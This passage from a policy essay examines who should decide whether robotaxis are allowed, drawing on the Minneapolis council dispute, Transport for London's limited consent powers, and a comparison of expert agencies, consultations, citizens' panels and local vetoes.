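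The safety argument for a human monitor is weak, because people tend to take over too slowly, and the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg had a safety driver on board. The jobs argument is stronger, because the rule would create jobs for monitors. Whether to protect jobs is also a question for an elected council, and it can't be decided from crash rates. But combining the two arguments made the proposal hard to judge. Suppose a monitor costs $16 an hour and a robotaxi completes two rides an hour. The rule would add $8 to every ride. A council that thought this price worth paying to protect drivers could have defended it openly, or considered a tax on rides to pay for retraining.

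Minneapolis also shows that "let the people decide" can be ambiguous, because voters had elected both the council majority and the mayor who blocked it. That week, the council in neighbouring St Paul took a slower course and asked the planning commission to study the vehicles and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection.

### London's one chance to refuse

In Britain the dispute is over which level of government should decide. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the national Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency handles permits for self-driving passenger services. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance, explains that a company also needs consent from the local body that licenses taxis or, if its service resembles a bus service, from the body that controls buses. Traffic authorities have only a right to be consulted. In London, the consenting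 body is Transport for London (TfL), which answers to the mayor.

TfL can refuse consent at the start but has little power afterwards. Its strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the London Assembly that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street" (quoted in Wright's 2026 opinion column, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*). TfL can try to negotiate promises before it consents, but it is unclear who could enforce them. This gives a cautious authority a reason to refuse services it might have accepted on trial, because it can't withdraw its consent if the trial goes badly.

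The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the power to grant permits moved to TfL, and was not persuaded that London should welcome the services at all. It heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and questioned the companies' safety claims. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the committee also wants TfL to be able to withdraw permits and limit the number of vehicles, and that the mayor, Sadiq Khan, is lobbying for more powers and has raised the possibility of a cap. On 3 December the Assembly called for research into using the technology mainly for public transport (London Assembly, *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

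The national government promises independent assessment and enforcement of safety, and sees an economic opportunity. UK Parliament records show it is also setting up a panel to advise on access for disabled people. There is a good safety argument for national control, since braking works the same way in Leeds as in London and few councils could afford to check it. Disabled passengers would also benefit from a service that doesn't stop at a council boundary. However, ministers' enthusiasm varies too. Wright describes Keir Starmer's government as notably keen on robotaxis and Andy Burnham's as uneasy about the pace.

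No company had tested the new system by mid-October. Uber and Wayve, a British developer, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a licensed driver who is ready to intervene and legally responsible for the journey. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that no operator had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process in London. For now, Londoners therefore have the arrangement that Minneapolis councillors wanted, without anyone having voted for it.

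### Ways of sharing the decision

Deciding whether to allow robotaxis involves at least four questions: what the facts are, how safe the vehicles must be, who may be exposed to the danger, and whether people want the service. Governments can divide these questions between experts and citizens in several ways.

| Method | Facts | Safety threshold | Who bears the risk | Is the technology wanted? | Main failure |
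|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agency | Agency | Agency, within the law | Agency, often without stating it | Legislature, if anyone | Grows close to the industry |
| Consultation | Agency, using evidence sent in | Agency, after hearing views | Agency, after hearing views | Usually settled beforehand | Organised groups send most of the answers |
| Citizens' panel | Specialists, whom citizens question | Citizens advise | Citizens advise | Citizens advise, if asked | Officials can ignore the advice |
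| Analysis and deliberation | Analysts, on questions agreed with those affected | Participants advise, agency decides | Participants advise, agency decides | Open to discussion at the start | Slow, and easy to stall |
| Local veto | National regulator | National minimum, which a locality can in effect raise | Locality | Locality | Well-organised local groups can control it |

An expert agency can examine code and crash data and decide quickly. But its staff meet the companies every week and may hope to work for them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit, a process now known as capture. One of the California commissioners who voted to expand robotaxis had been a senior lawyer at Cruise. This gave San Franciscans a reason to doubt his vote, though it doesn't show that the vote was wrong.

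Consultation costs little and lets outsiders correct an agency's factual errors, but responding takes time and knowledge. Companies pay people to do it, while a cyclist whose safety might change slightly has little reason to read a 100-page document, so an official who counts the responses will learn mostly which groups are organised.

Citizens' panels avoid much of this problem because organisers choose the members by lot or by quota, so an interest group can't easily fill a panel with its supporters. In 2024 Cass, Brown and colleagues at the University of Leeds held eight deliberative workshops on self-driving vehicles. UKERC's *Investigating Public Views on (Shared) Autonomous Vehicles* describes some of the methods. Participants chose which kinds of transport to compare and which criteria to use, decided how much each criterion should count, and gave the scores. They therefore controlled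 the question as well as the answer, whereas facilitators had mostly controlled the question in the British safety workshops. Most participants compared self-driving vehicles with other ways of travelling instead of comparing one self-driving fleet with another.

Organisers can still steer a panel through their choice of speakers, and officials can ignore its recommendations. A government can make ignoring a panel less likely by promising in advance to respond, or by linking the panel to a binding decision, as Ireland did with abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalisation in 2017, and voters approved a change to the constitution the next year. A council could promise a public vote on whether to allow robotaxis at all, though a vote on every permit would be unreasonable.

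The US National Research Council, which advised the federal government on science, proposed a more thorough combination in *Understanding Risk* (1996). Analysis uses systematic methods to answer factual questions, while in deliberation officials, experts and affected people discuss and decide what matters. Each repeatedly informs the other. For a robotaxi fleet, residents and firefighters might first ask for figures on blocked emergency vehicles as well as injuries. Analysts would collect the figures and report their uncertainty, perhaps in a table like the one above. The group would then discuss which error was worse, ask for missing figures and advise the agency, which would still make the decision and answer for it.

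This method leaves factual claims to the people best able to check them, and it fits the division between technical and political phases that Collins and Evans propose. It also addresses Jasanoff and Wynne's complaint that officials define the question too early. But it is slow, and a company or campaign that benefits from delay can keep asking for another study. The council recognised that routine decisions need much less discussion than novel or disputed ones. A deadline would also help, with a rule for what happens when it passes. Opponents gain from delay if the default is refusal, and the company gains if it is approval.

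A local veto gives the most social authority to the people who live with the vehicles. It also fits the view of the two-thirds of the British public who wanted introduction to depend on majority support, although a council's majority is not the same as the public's. Its main weakness is the influence of small groups with a lot at stake, which the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose robotaxis would cost 1,000 drivers $20,000 a year each and save a million residents $30 a year each. Residents would gain $30 million in total and drivers would lose $20 million, but each driver would have far more reason than each resident to attend the council meeting.

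On its campaign page *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), the IWGB union asks Londoners to press the mayor to use his power to refuse the vehicles. It estimates that 100,000 private-hire drivers work in the capital. Officials should hear the union because it is open about its interest and its members could lose heavily, and they could meet part of its case by making companies pay for retraining. The companies are organised too. Waymo has published its vision for London and says it is ready to earn the city's consent. If the mayor hears only from the union and Waymo, he will learn little about what other Londoners, such as wheelchair users and bus passengers, would prefer.

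Time limits would make a local veto more flexible. If TfL could consent to 50 vehicles for a year, with a right to withdraw, it could allow a service without exposing the whole city to its risks, and a refusal by one mayor would not bind the next. Companies would then risk losing a service they had paid to set up, so the conditions for renewal would need to be public from the start.
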